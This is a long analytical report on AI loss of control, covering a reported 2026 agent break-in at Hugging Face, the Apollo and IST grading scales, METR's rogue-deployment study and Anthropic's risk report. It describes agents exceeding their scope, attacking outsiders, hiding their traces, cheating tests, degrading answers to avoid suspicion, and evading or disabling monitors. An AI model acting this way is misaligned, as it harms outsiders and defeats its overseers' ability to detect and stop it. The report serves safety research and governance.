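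OpenAI could have ended the runs at any point, so humanity as a whole did not lose control. For eight days, however, nobody knew enough to use that power against the attack. OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. Hugging Face knew about the attack from 13 July at the latest, but it did not know where the agents were, and the two companies had not been in touch.

The incident also combines the two forms of loss of control. The agents actively worked around their limits, while people who had seen warning signs let them continue, which is closer to the passive form. The inquiry did not cover those people's decisions, which makes it harder to say which contributed more. The available evidence suggests that the human failure came first and would have been easier to correct.

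This case probably came closest to a loss of control in the strict sense on the afternoon of 19 July. By then, agents held administrator rights over the cluster that supported their own sandboxes, and the secrets they had read included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. Their position resembled that of the supplier agent that can edit both its log and the list of people allowed to revoke its access. OpenAI does not describe any attempt by the agents to use these powers to resist a shutdown, and staff could presumably still have cut off the models by other means. But some of the controls people relied on that afternoon worked only because the agents had not interfered with them.

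## Two scales for grading a loss of control

Whether OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026 depends on the definition. Two groups had already proposed treating loss of control as a matter of degree rather than as a yes or no question. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, grades an event by how much damage it does and how hard the damage is to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, looks at how AI systems behave and what that behaviour might lead to. The two scales lead to quite different assessments of that summer's events.

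### Apollo's three degrees

Writing for Apollo, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of event:

- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- A *bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A *strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

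Apollo does not count a deviation as a loss of control at all.

"Bounded" refers to limits on what a system may do in "bounded autonomy", but to limits on the total damage to society in "bounded loss of control", where the system may have broken every limit on its authority. Apollo's use of "strict" is also narrower than usual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts any loss of control that would be extremely costly to reverse, which includes much of Apollo's middle degree.

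Apollo distinguishes degrees of loss of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to prevent the system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence doesn't measure whether anyone can undo the effects, so a data theft that ends within the hour scores low even if the thief keeps the copies permanently.

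The team read 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies to see where researchers' own examples fall. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. Four of the 12 are strict because they end in human extinction, the other eight are bounded, and none is a deviation. The bounded scenarios are two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a large war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

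Stix and colleagues use cost as a proxy for both axes. They reason that disasters usually cost more when they hurt more people or take longer to stop, and that economists have already priced many power cuts, pandemics and hurricanes. The scenarios contained too little detail about persistence to price it separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes. They acknowledge this and think it does little harm for these 12 cases, but it places every scenario on the diagonal of their chart.

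The measurement is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion).

A loss of $1 scores 0, the extinction scenarios score about 100, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. If the hypothetical supplier agent emptied an $80,000 account, the loss would score 33. The border between deviation and bounded loss of control is at 62, or $1.4 billion. Apollo got this figure by adjusting a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment for inflation. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

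The border is less firm than the figure suggests. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, 21 times as much, so a border anywhere in that gap would fit the scenarios equally well. The same government assessment set the threshold for attacks on physical infrastructure at only $100 million. A $500 million blackout caused by an AI system would therefore be a national event by the government's standard but a deviation by Apollo's. Stix and colleagues say their boundaries are not meant to be exact.

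They also infer from the absence of small scenarios that "loss of control" does not refer to small events. That inference seems weak, because professional scenario writers mostly write about catastrophes. Usage has since shifted toward including smaller events. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, apply the term to the summer's events, though nobody estimates that those cost anywhere near a billion dollars.

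A single measure of cost also can't represent an agent that has misspent 300 euros and that nobody can switch off. This loss of control is low in severity and very high in persistence, but measured in money it is a trivial deviation. Apollo's definitions could cover this case, although its chart has no way to show it.

### What to govern while the causes are unclear

Apollo's practical advice does not depend on the chart. Researchers disagree about which capabilities and tendencies would let a system escape control, and how much of each it would need, so Stix and colleagues recommend governing three things outside the model that people can already decide.

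*Deployment context* is the task a system is given and the setting it works in. Deployers should ask whether the context is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether one failure could spread through connected systems. *Affordances* are the means of affecting the world that are available in a system's environment, such as an internet connection. Deployers should remove those the task doesn't need and think through every action the rest would make possible. *Permissions* are the authorisations to use those means. Deployers should grant the fewest the task needs, and weigh the benefits of wider permissions against the loss of oversight. Stix and colleagues add that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more affordances and permissions.

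The difference between an affordance and a permission matters in OpenAI's case. Its agents had permission to use the package service only for installing software, but the service also gave them a message board and a way onto the internet. A review of everything the service made possible might have caught this, but it would have been hard to do when the flaws were unknown and the agents could write their own programs. Removing an affordance is the more dependable part of the advice.

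Apollo also expects that AI systems will still need such limits after the alignment problem is solved. Even a system that pursues the right goals can malfunction, and if it has enough access, a malfunction could set off a loss of control.

### IST's indicators and warning levels

Military intelligence analysts in the Cold War drew up lists of what an enemy would have to do before an attack, such as moving troops, and then watched for those things. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt this method for IST. An *indicator* is a behaviour that would be worrying if it happened. An *indication* is documented evidence that it has happened, in a laboratory or in ordinary use. They propose seven indicators:

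- *Scheming*: covertly pursuing goals that differ from the intended ones while appearing to comply.
- *Manipulation*: exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight, or influencing operators to gain access.
- *Deception*: systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- *Self-preservation*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: obtaining access, tools, money or human help beyond what people allowed.
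- *Goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but is not the one people intended.
- *Drift*: gradually losing aligned behaviour over time in use.

The indications then determine a warning level. The scale resembles the British terrorism threat levels, which IST cites as a model.

| Level | Conditions in IST's table |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Normal operation, with no indications in research, testing or production |
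| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; sporadic behaviour in deployment |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together in one system or context; signs that the behaviour is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
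| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems able to operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms, including containment, fundamentally compromised, with corrections failing and harm at scale; or a system successfully pursuing misaligned objectives by itself, with effects cascading through other systems |

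"Production" means real use, not testing. The table joins many of its conditions with "and/or", so two careful readers could disagree about how many must hold before the level rises. It also mixes a scale for an overall situation, like a country's terrorism threat level, with a scale for the severity of a single event. For example, "widespread production incidents" can only describe the state of the world, while "three or more indicators in a single case" describes one event.

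Grading also requires judging why a system did something. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the deletion could not be reversed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find deception, scheming and self-preservation in this incident, while Apollo calls it a deviation. The fake records are hard to explain innocently, but the claim about reversing the deletion may simply have been a mistake, which language models often make.

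Other indicators are broad enough to cover ordinary faults. IST counts insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis of more than 7,700 AI-generated files in which about 12% had security flaws. If such flaws qualify as indications, then indications were already widespread in production before the summer.

### The summer of 2026 on both scales

On 6 August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) graded the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) at Level 2 because the behaviour had reached real systems and all three cases showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. It also identified three shared conditions: people had disabled some safety filters, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

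Apollo published its taxonomy eight months before these incidents, so the classifications here apply its criteria but are not Apollo's own. All three incidents look like deviations. In Anthropic's and AISI's cases, the harm was small and people could easily end the runs once they knew. The Hugging Face break-in is less clear-cut. No total cost has been published, but if the clean-up took 500 engineers three months at $500,000 a year each, it cost $62.5 million, which scores 53. The cost would have to be 22 times higher to reach the border. The training run that OpenAI put on hold might add a good deal, but probably not that much.

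Its persistence was also fairly low. Hugging Face's timeline covers four and a half days of the agents' activity, according to IST's commentary, but Hugging Face locked them out, and OpenAI stopped the runs when it tried. The best argument for a higher score is that the agents left behind keys that other agents later used, so the harmful process could restart without the original attackers.

| Incident | On Apollo's criteria | Indicators IST found | IST's grade | Highest level with a matching condition in IST's table |
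|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Deviation | Unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic's tests | Deviation | Unauthorised resource acquisition | 2 | 4 |
| AISI's test | Deviation | Unauthorised resource acquisition, deception, manipulation | 2 | 4 |

The last column comes from comparing the incidents with IST's table, which does little to settle how severe the incidents were. Measurable harm is one condition for Level 4, and both Hugging Face and the companies in Anthropic's incidents suffered some. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but its case had three indicators and an agent that edited its earlier activity to hide what it had done. All three would be severe if one matching condition were enough, but none would be if Level 4 also requires widespread incidents.

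Level 3 seems the best fit. Three organisations saw a consistent pattern within a few months, and two of the cases combined several indicators. The behaviour was also growing more capable, since IST notes in its commentary that earlier OpenAI models had met the same barrier and given up. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that all seven indicators had already appeared in production as well as in research, although they declined to name a current level. Isolated production incidents are enough for Level 2, so on that evidence the world had reached it before the summer. A grade of 2 in August would therefore imply that hundreds of agents breaking into another company did not raise the level.

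IST could reply that the agents were being tested and had not been deployed, which counts against calling these production incidents. It also made its assessment three weeks before OpenAI and the independent investigators published their reports, when much less was known about how the agents had cooperated and tampered with their own records.

IST's grade is a warning even at Level 2, whereas a deviation is the lowest of Apollo's degrees. The scales differ most over near misses. When an agent in AISI's test tried to get malicious code into a public software project, the maintainer refused. If the maintainer had accepted the code and thousands of companies had installed it, the damage could have been enormous, even though the agent's behaviour up to that point would have been the same. A scale based on damage scores the two outcomes very differently because it includes the maintainer's good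 judgement. The refusal is what matters to an insurer adding up the year's losses, but it is mostly luck for anyone trying to predict what the next agent will do.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse, but their scale has no way to mark them.

The scales can also disagree in the other direction. IST's indicators mostly describe a system that deceives people, resists them or pursues the wrong goal. Suppose an ordinary software fault in an AI system that balances a power grid causes a blackout that costs billions of dollars and that engineers struggle to end. Under Apollo's criteria, this would be a bounded loss of control, but the system might have shown none of IST's indicators before the blackout.

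### Halfway to what?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, offered a much more alarming measure than either scale. Speaking only for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compared the break-in with the cheating on tests that was known six months earlier, and wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" from there to a full AI takeover. She was estimating distance, not the probability of a takeover. She bases the estimate on the agents' motives and on what they achieved, both of which she found far more severe than in any earlier public case.

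Cotra's surprise is informative because she had read more of the evidence than almost anyone outside OpenAI, and she lists five things she had got wrong beforehand, including the number of agents and how willingly they helped one another. Her percentage is harder to use because it depends on what is being measured. Apollo's logarithmic scale runs from a loss of $1 to extinction, valued at $550 trillion. Its halfway point is about $23 million, which the break-in may well have passed. On a linear scale, $23 million is a negligible fraction of the total. Cotra was using neither scale, but any claim to be halfway is hard to interpret until someone defines the steps.

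### Control as setting and achieving goals

Both scales grade loss of control but do little to define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not have come about anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it would happen anyway.

On this definition, a person or group needs four things to be in control:

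- They can set goals and change them.
- They have a working control loop, which means that they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Chin and colleagues take the term for this, *requisite variety*, from cybernetics.
- The goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole.

Each of these can fail partly, and a failure at one level need not spread to the next. Control also depends on whose goals are at stake. During the break-in, OpenAI could intervene but had not sensed the attack. Hugging Face sensed it, decided how to respond and shut the agents out, so its loop worked, though a little late. OpenAI failed at a lower-level goal, running a fair test of its models' hacking skills, but could still run the company.

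People can lose control in this sense to very modest AI. The paper's examples include an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy and a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges in that court can no longer do their work reliably, even though no AI system has taken charge and nobody has failed to switch one off. Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for losing control has existed for a long time and requires nothing close to superintelligence.

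This seriously challenges the idea of a single line between control and its loss. If control comes in degrees, at several levels and for many different people, any one threshold ignores most of what matters to somebody. The definition also covers passive loss of control, which both scales largely miss. The firm whose accountant stopped reading the supplier agent's log has lost the sensing part of its control loop, yet the agent shows none of IST's indicators and the losses are tiny by Apollo's standards. Stix and colleagues deliberately left out humanity's gradual disempowerment because its outcomes are too uncertain to quantify.

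The definition is so broad that it covers almost any failure. A court swamped with forgeries by human clerks has lost control in the same way, so AI is incidental to the definition. The definition also allows people to be in control of their lives without controlling the AI systems around them, which Chin and colleagues count as an advantage. It may be an advantage while those systems happen to deliver what people want. The requirement that people can change their goals provides some protection, because they no longer count as in control if they change their minds and the systems carry on regardless. But by then they would already need a way to switch the systems off, which the definition does not require them to have.

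### Why responders still want a threshold

A scale of degrees may describe a loss of control better than a yes-or-no label, but responders still have to decide whether to act, for example by shutting down a cluster. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found "no clear thresholds" for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Their report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published in July by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, also found no consensus on the best warning signs. It recommended a shared definition of loss of control and escalation procedures that developers rehearse.

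Neither scale specifies when to act. Damage is a poor trigger because responders learn the total only afterwards, and a company that waited for $1.4 billion in losses would act far too late. IST's levels are better suited to the purpose, but its table doesn't assign an action to any of the conditions it describes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be deployed at scale, and that they may act faster than people can respond.

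Safety engineers use a stricter standard. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats control as lost whenever a system operates outside its safety constraints, the bounds within which it is safe. By this standard, a Waymo taxi entering a closed lane would be a small loss of control. This dilutes the term, but it gives each operator a specific limit to check while the system is running. The standard works only if someone wrote the constraint down beforehand. Before the summer's tests, neither Anthropic nor AISI had told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

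American agencies have since moved towards a threshold for attention, if not for emergencies. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. None were processed. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a reporting process.

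NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published the same month, defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for highly capable AI, including systems that companies are training now.) The policies may be implicit, so the definition covers agents that attacked outsiders whom no instruction had mentioned. It requires no minimum damage, so near misses can qualify. The practices, which include notifying the government, are voluntary, and developers have wide discretion over what counts as "significant". They could classify twenty visa forms that nobody processed either way.

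Different responses should probably have different thresholds. If pausing a test costs $20,000 and letting a real incident run costs $20 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident exceeds 1 in 1,000. If the only way to stop the system is to close a public service at a cost of $10 million, the chance has to exceed 1 in 2. Cheap and reversible responses should therefore have very low thresholds, which is the logic behind OpenAI's new rule that staff pause a run unless they can quickly show that a severe alert is false. Expensive responses need stronger evidence, and graded warning levels could help there if each came with an agreed action.

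### Containing an agent without controlling it

Apollo defines its degrees partly by how easily people can contain an event. Containing an agent limits where its effects can go, but controlling it also requires people to see what it is doing, direct it and stop it. During the break-in, Hugging Face could contain the agents but couldn't switch them off, and OpenAI, which could, had failed to contain them.

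Containment can also work as designed and still not be enough, as happened in AISI's test. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, explains that what the agents could do was "simply broader" than what their testers meant them to do. Closing that gap required limiting the agents' actions or having someone watch them, not a stronger sandbox.

Laboratories moved quickly to lock down their test environments after the summer. But containment depends on detection, which Verma finds lacking, because people repair a barrier only after they learn that something has got through. RAND's researchers similarly say that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

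Containment still has one advantage over every other safeguard, because it can work even when people understand nothing about the agent. A sealed machine with no connections protects outsiders from a deceptive model about as well as from an honest one. But such a machine can't do much work. People deploy agents to send messages, change files and spend money, and each connection they open for these tasks makes them rely less on containment and more on being able to see and stop what the agent does.

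## METR's study of agents used inside AI companies

The agents that AI companies use internally have many such connections. They write code and run experiments on the computers that will train the next models, and they often run on models that nobody outside the company has seen. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess companies regularly for near-term risk from loss of control and combine the results into an assessment of the whole industry.

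METR published the first result, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May 2026. It covers agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether a company's authorised agents could set up unauthorised ones. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

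### Agents nobody knows about

METR defines a *rogue deployment* as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Suppose the supplier agent used its firm's cloud account to start a second agent with a separate login. The accountant could revoke the first agent's access immediately and believe the problem was solved, while the second agent kept running.

This is the step from bounded autonomy towards loss of control, because people can't stop an agent or change its limits if they don't know it exists. When an agent oversteps in plain view, as Summer Yue's did, its owner can at least run to the computer and try to stop it.

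A rogue deployment is not automatically a loss of control in the strict sense. If the company found the second agent and shut it down within hours, it regained control with little effort. METR therefore also asked how *robust* a rogue deployment could be, meaning how hard the company could try to shut it down without succeeding. Apollo Research calls a similar property persistence.

### Means

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence on what the agents could do. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Where progress is easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents recreated some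 programs that would take a person weeks.

The agents did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video essay by a careers organisation that covers AI risk, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which got $5,000, four days of internet access and the goal of making as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs. The METR researcher David Rein also wrote 32 plans for getting round Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which plans were effective.

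Agents had most of the skills needed to start a small rogue deployment. An agent would have to obtain some computing power, set up machines to run other agents, and hide this from a user who isn't looking closely. 80,000 Hours estimates that such a deployment would probably amount to about one running copy of a leading model. Agents lacked the skills to keep a deployment going while people were trying to find it.

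### Motive

An agent can have a motive in METR's sense even if its only aim is to get more computing power to finish its task, not to gain freedom. 80,000 Hours recounts a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to solve a problem using an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account for accessing it had no credit left. Claude noted that the grader checked only the answers, searched online for somebody offering free access to a different model, and used that model instead.

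METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent exceeded its scope and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes one case in which an agent accidentally saw the correct answer, then made its own answer less precise so that the result wouldn't look suspicious.

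These cases do not show how often such incidents happen. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but listed only the 18 most interesting incidents. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI, and companies shared two more anonymously. The split among the public cases probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its agents behave. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the list stronger evidence than most collections of this kind.

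Secure AI Now cites the report's finding that agents cheated in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks. The rate for ordinary work is presumably much lower, since agents cheat most when a task is very hard or impossible. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

METR also looked for agents that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power and found none outside artificial scenarios. The evidence on motive therefore makes it much more plausible that an agent would start a small deployment to help it pass a test than one meant to last. An agent whose only goal is to pass the test has little reason to keep extra machines running afterwards, although it may still leave them on.

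### Opportunity

Secure AI Now reports that agents inside the companies often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and that METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee the agents' actions. Usually nobody decided that an agent needed so much access. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent typically inherits the permissions of the employee who starts it and works without asking for approval. The company enforces its access rules, but they were designed for employees, whom it had interviewed and could sue.

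Some limits were tighter. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers could run the model elsewhere. An agent using one employee's login would still have to persuade a second person.

Monitoring was the other main obstacle. The most capable models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read their reasoning had a good chance of detecting a plan. METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

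The best evidence for this comes from Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile Claude model. Rein disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR adds that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also read Rein's planning notes. Because a model does much of its planning in reasoning that monitors can read, METR concluded that evading them would be very hard for current models.

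That seems right for early 2026, but only if monitors don't take the reasoning at face value. One of Anthropic's monitors later did so with Mythos 5.

According to 80,000 Hours, Rein's overall estimate was that Anthropic's monitoring would probably miss any particular rogue action but would catch a badly misaligned model within days, or weeks at most. He estimated that Anthropic could then find and reverse most of what the model had done. Anthropic was the first company to invite an outsider in for such a test, so the weaknesses Rein found do not show that it was worse protected than other companies.

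### How much a deployment could survive

METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It did not find that any agent had started one. 80,000 Hours omits "plausibly" in its introduction and describes the models as pursuing "their own independent goals", but METR's evidence mostly concerns agents cheating at goals people had given them.

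The meaning of "robust" depends on how hard people are trying to find or stop the agents. The table lists the levels of effort that METR and 80,000 Hours describe.

| What people do | What the agents would have to manage | Evidence for February and March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee casually checks an agent's work | Keep the extra agents out of that employee's sight | Plausible for a small deployment |
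| The company runs routine security and monitoring | Avoid or disable monitors, or remove traces from the logs | No agent did this effectively in the 44 incidents, and routine monitoring could have caught them all if the companies had applied it |
| Staff actively investigate | Stay hidden while people compare logs, bills and network traffic | Agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale |
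| The company makes shutting the agents down a high priority | Keep running anyway | Agents could not make a deployment robust to this |

Small deployments are much more plausible than robust ones, partly because the risk of detection grows with each action. Suppose each action has a 2% chance of exposing the agents. A deployment that takes 20 actions to set up goes unnoticed about two times in three (0.98 to the power of 20 is 0.67). One that needs 300 actions to spread and maintain itself goes unnoticed about once in 430 attempts. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which favors the company. If its monitoring has a blind spot and all 300 actions fall inside it, the long deployment may be as likely to go unnoticed as the short one.

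The third row of the table doesn't cover small deployments, because METR's statement about active investigations applies only to deployments of significant scale. A single extra agent might stay hidden even during an investigation. The bottom two rows also apply only once the company has started to act, and someone must first notice a reason to act. A company with excellent investigators but poor routine monitoring could therefore host a fragile rogue deployment for months. Nobody would be controlling that deployment, even though it would not count as a loss of control under the strict definition.

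### The terms on which companies took part

METR says the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether any companies started the pilot besides the four that finished it.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note. But the companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. METR had less independence in earlier work, when companies had to approve some of its evaluation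 reports.

METR depends on good relations with the companies it assesses, and says this affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

The lack of comparisons between companies seems the most harmful of these concessions. An industry-wide finding that monitoring is "of variable quality" doesn't identify the companies with poor monitoring, and a rogue deployment needs only one such company. Customers and regulators can't press a company to improve without knowing which one it is. Secure AI Now argues that Congress should require by law what METR had to ask for, which would at least stop companies from quietly dropping out.

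METR cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse incidents than those on its list. It also used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade the severity of each incident within a broad tier. Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7, so the model graded some of its own misconduct.

### The forecast and the summer

METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the months after its assessment. Agents' capabilities have clearly grown since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI models can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown nearly fivefold between mid-March and late November. But these are largely software tasks, at which agents were already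 strong, so the trend provides little evidence about whether agents have overcome their weakness at stealth, which METR's conclusion relied on.

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a test of the forecast, though it only partly fits the definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI had launched the agents and knew they were running, but it did not know about or permit their attack. Hundreds of agents cooperated, far more than the single extra copy that had seemed plausible in the spring. They also showed some robustness by getting back online after OpenAI's repair in early July.

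The summer's incidents confirmed METR's claim that agents could do unauthorised things unnoticed, and on a larger scale than METR had described. They did not establish the rise in robustness that METR forecast, at least against a company that is trying to find and stop its agents. OpenAI stopped the runs when it tried, so the incidents did not show that agents could survive a determined shutdown. Nor did they show that agents had learned to evade good monitoring, because OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on those tests. In October, Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, still judged current systems relatively bad at concealing what they do, and pointed out that the recent incidents had left a great deal of evidence in reasoning and logs.

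The incident also weakens the reassurance about motive, because many agents joined the attack even though they could have passed without it. An agent's interest in its task may therefore poorly predict when it will stop.

The inquiry into the break-in could not determine how much opportunity contributed to the problem, because Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. Wijk and Ajeya Cotra had led the *Frontier Risk Report*, which treats safeguards as one of three parts of the question. METR had asked for broader investigations soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Such a full investigation could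 take weeks or months.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company study in late 2026, but had not published a second *Frontier Risk Report* by early December. Its work that autumn was narrower. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's account of its models. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but that report addressed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

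## Anthropic's risk report on its own models

Outsiders rarely get the access METR had for its study of agents used inside AI companies, so most of the public case that the newest models remain under control comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, makes that case for the models the company had on 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in those models as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February.

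The rating covers only the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation will use that access, on its own initiative, to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code that would help future models, escape to outside computers, and a lasting rogue deployment inside the company. The rating excludes mistakes, such as an agent losing an instruction and emptying somebody's inbox.

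The assessment focuses on Claude Mythos 5, which attacked outsiders in the summer's security tests, and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

### How the argument fits together

Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. It has reason to think that *known* misalignment exists. Unknown *pervasive* misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, and unknown *context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind,

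risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critique of the document, Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, meaning it is true by definition and proves nothing by itself. The conclusion depends on the grades Anthropic gives the factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
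|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate grade | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | No separate grade | Low, allowing for how likely it is | Likely |

A made-up example shows which grades matter most. Suppose known misalignment is certain, would do 2 units of harm, and safeguards fail to prevent a tenth of it. The risk is 1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing, would do 1,000 units, and safeguards fail to prevent half. The risk is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5, which is 25 times as high. Nearly all of the risk then comes from pervasive misalignment, so the total depends heavily on a small probability that nobody can measure directly.

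According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims imply a "very low" risk from these three kinds, but the company rated it "low" because it had become less certain of its own reasoning. That seems sensible, since an argument with this many steps can easily be wrong somewhere.

### What the models can do

The first and most important claim is that the models probably lack strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence. In Anthropic's tests, the models did badly at reasoning in ways nobody can read, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave. In the spring, METR had similarly judged agents poor at stealth.

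Most of the other claims depend on this one. Anthropic repeatedly argues that it has looked for severe misalignment and not found it, which is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. In the invented example, strong covert capabilities would raise two factors. The chance of pervasive misalignment might rise from 1% to 5%, because clean test results would be weaker evidence, and safeguards might miss 90% of the harm instead of half. Together, these changes would raise the risk from 5 to 45.

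Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but objects that the evidence comes from tests. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and perform badly on purpose. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that it may have underestimated these capabilities, and accepts that many of its other claims would fail in that case.

### How they tend to behave

Anthropic does not claim that its models are fully aligned. In an earlier assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model showed "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks". It found no dangerous long-term goals behind this and concluded that the tendency did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm. Anthropic takes much the same view of known misalignment in its August report.

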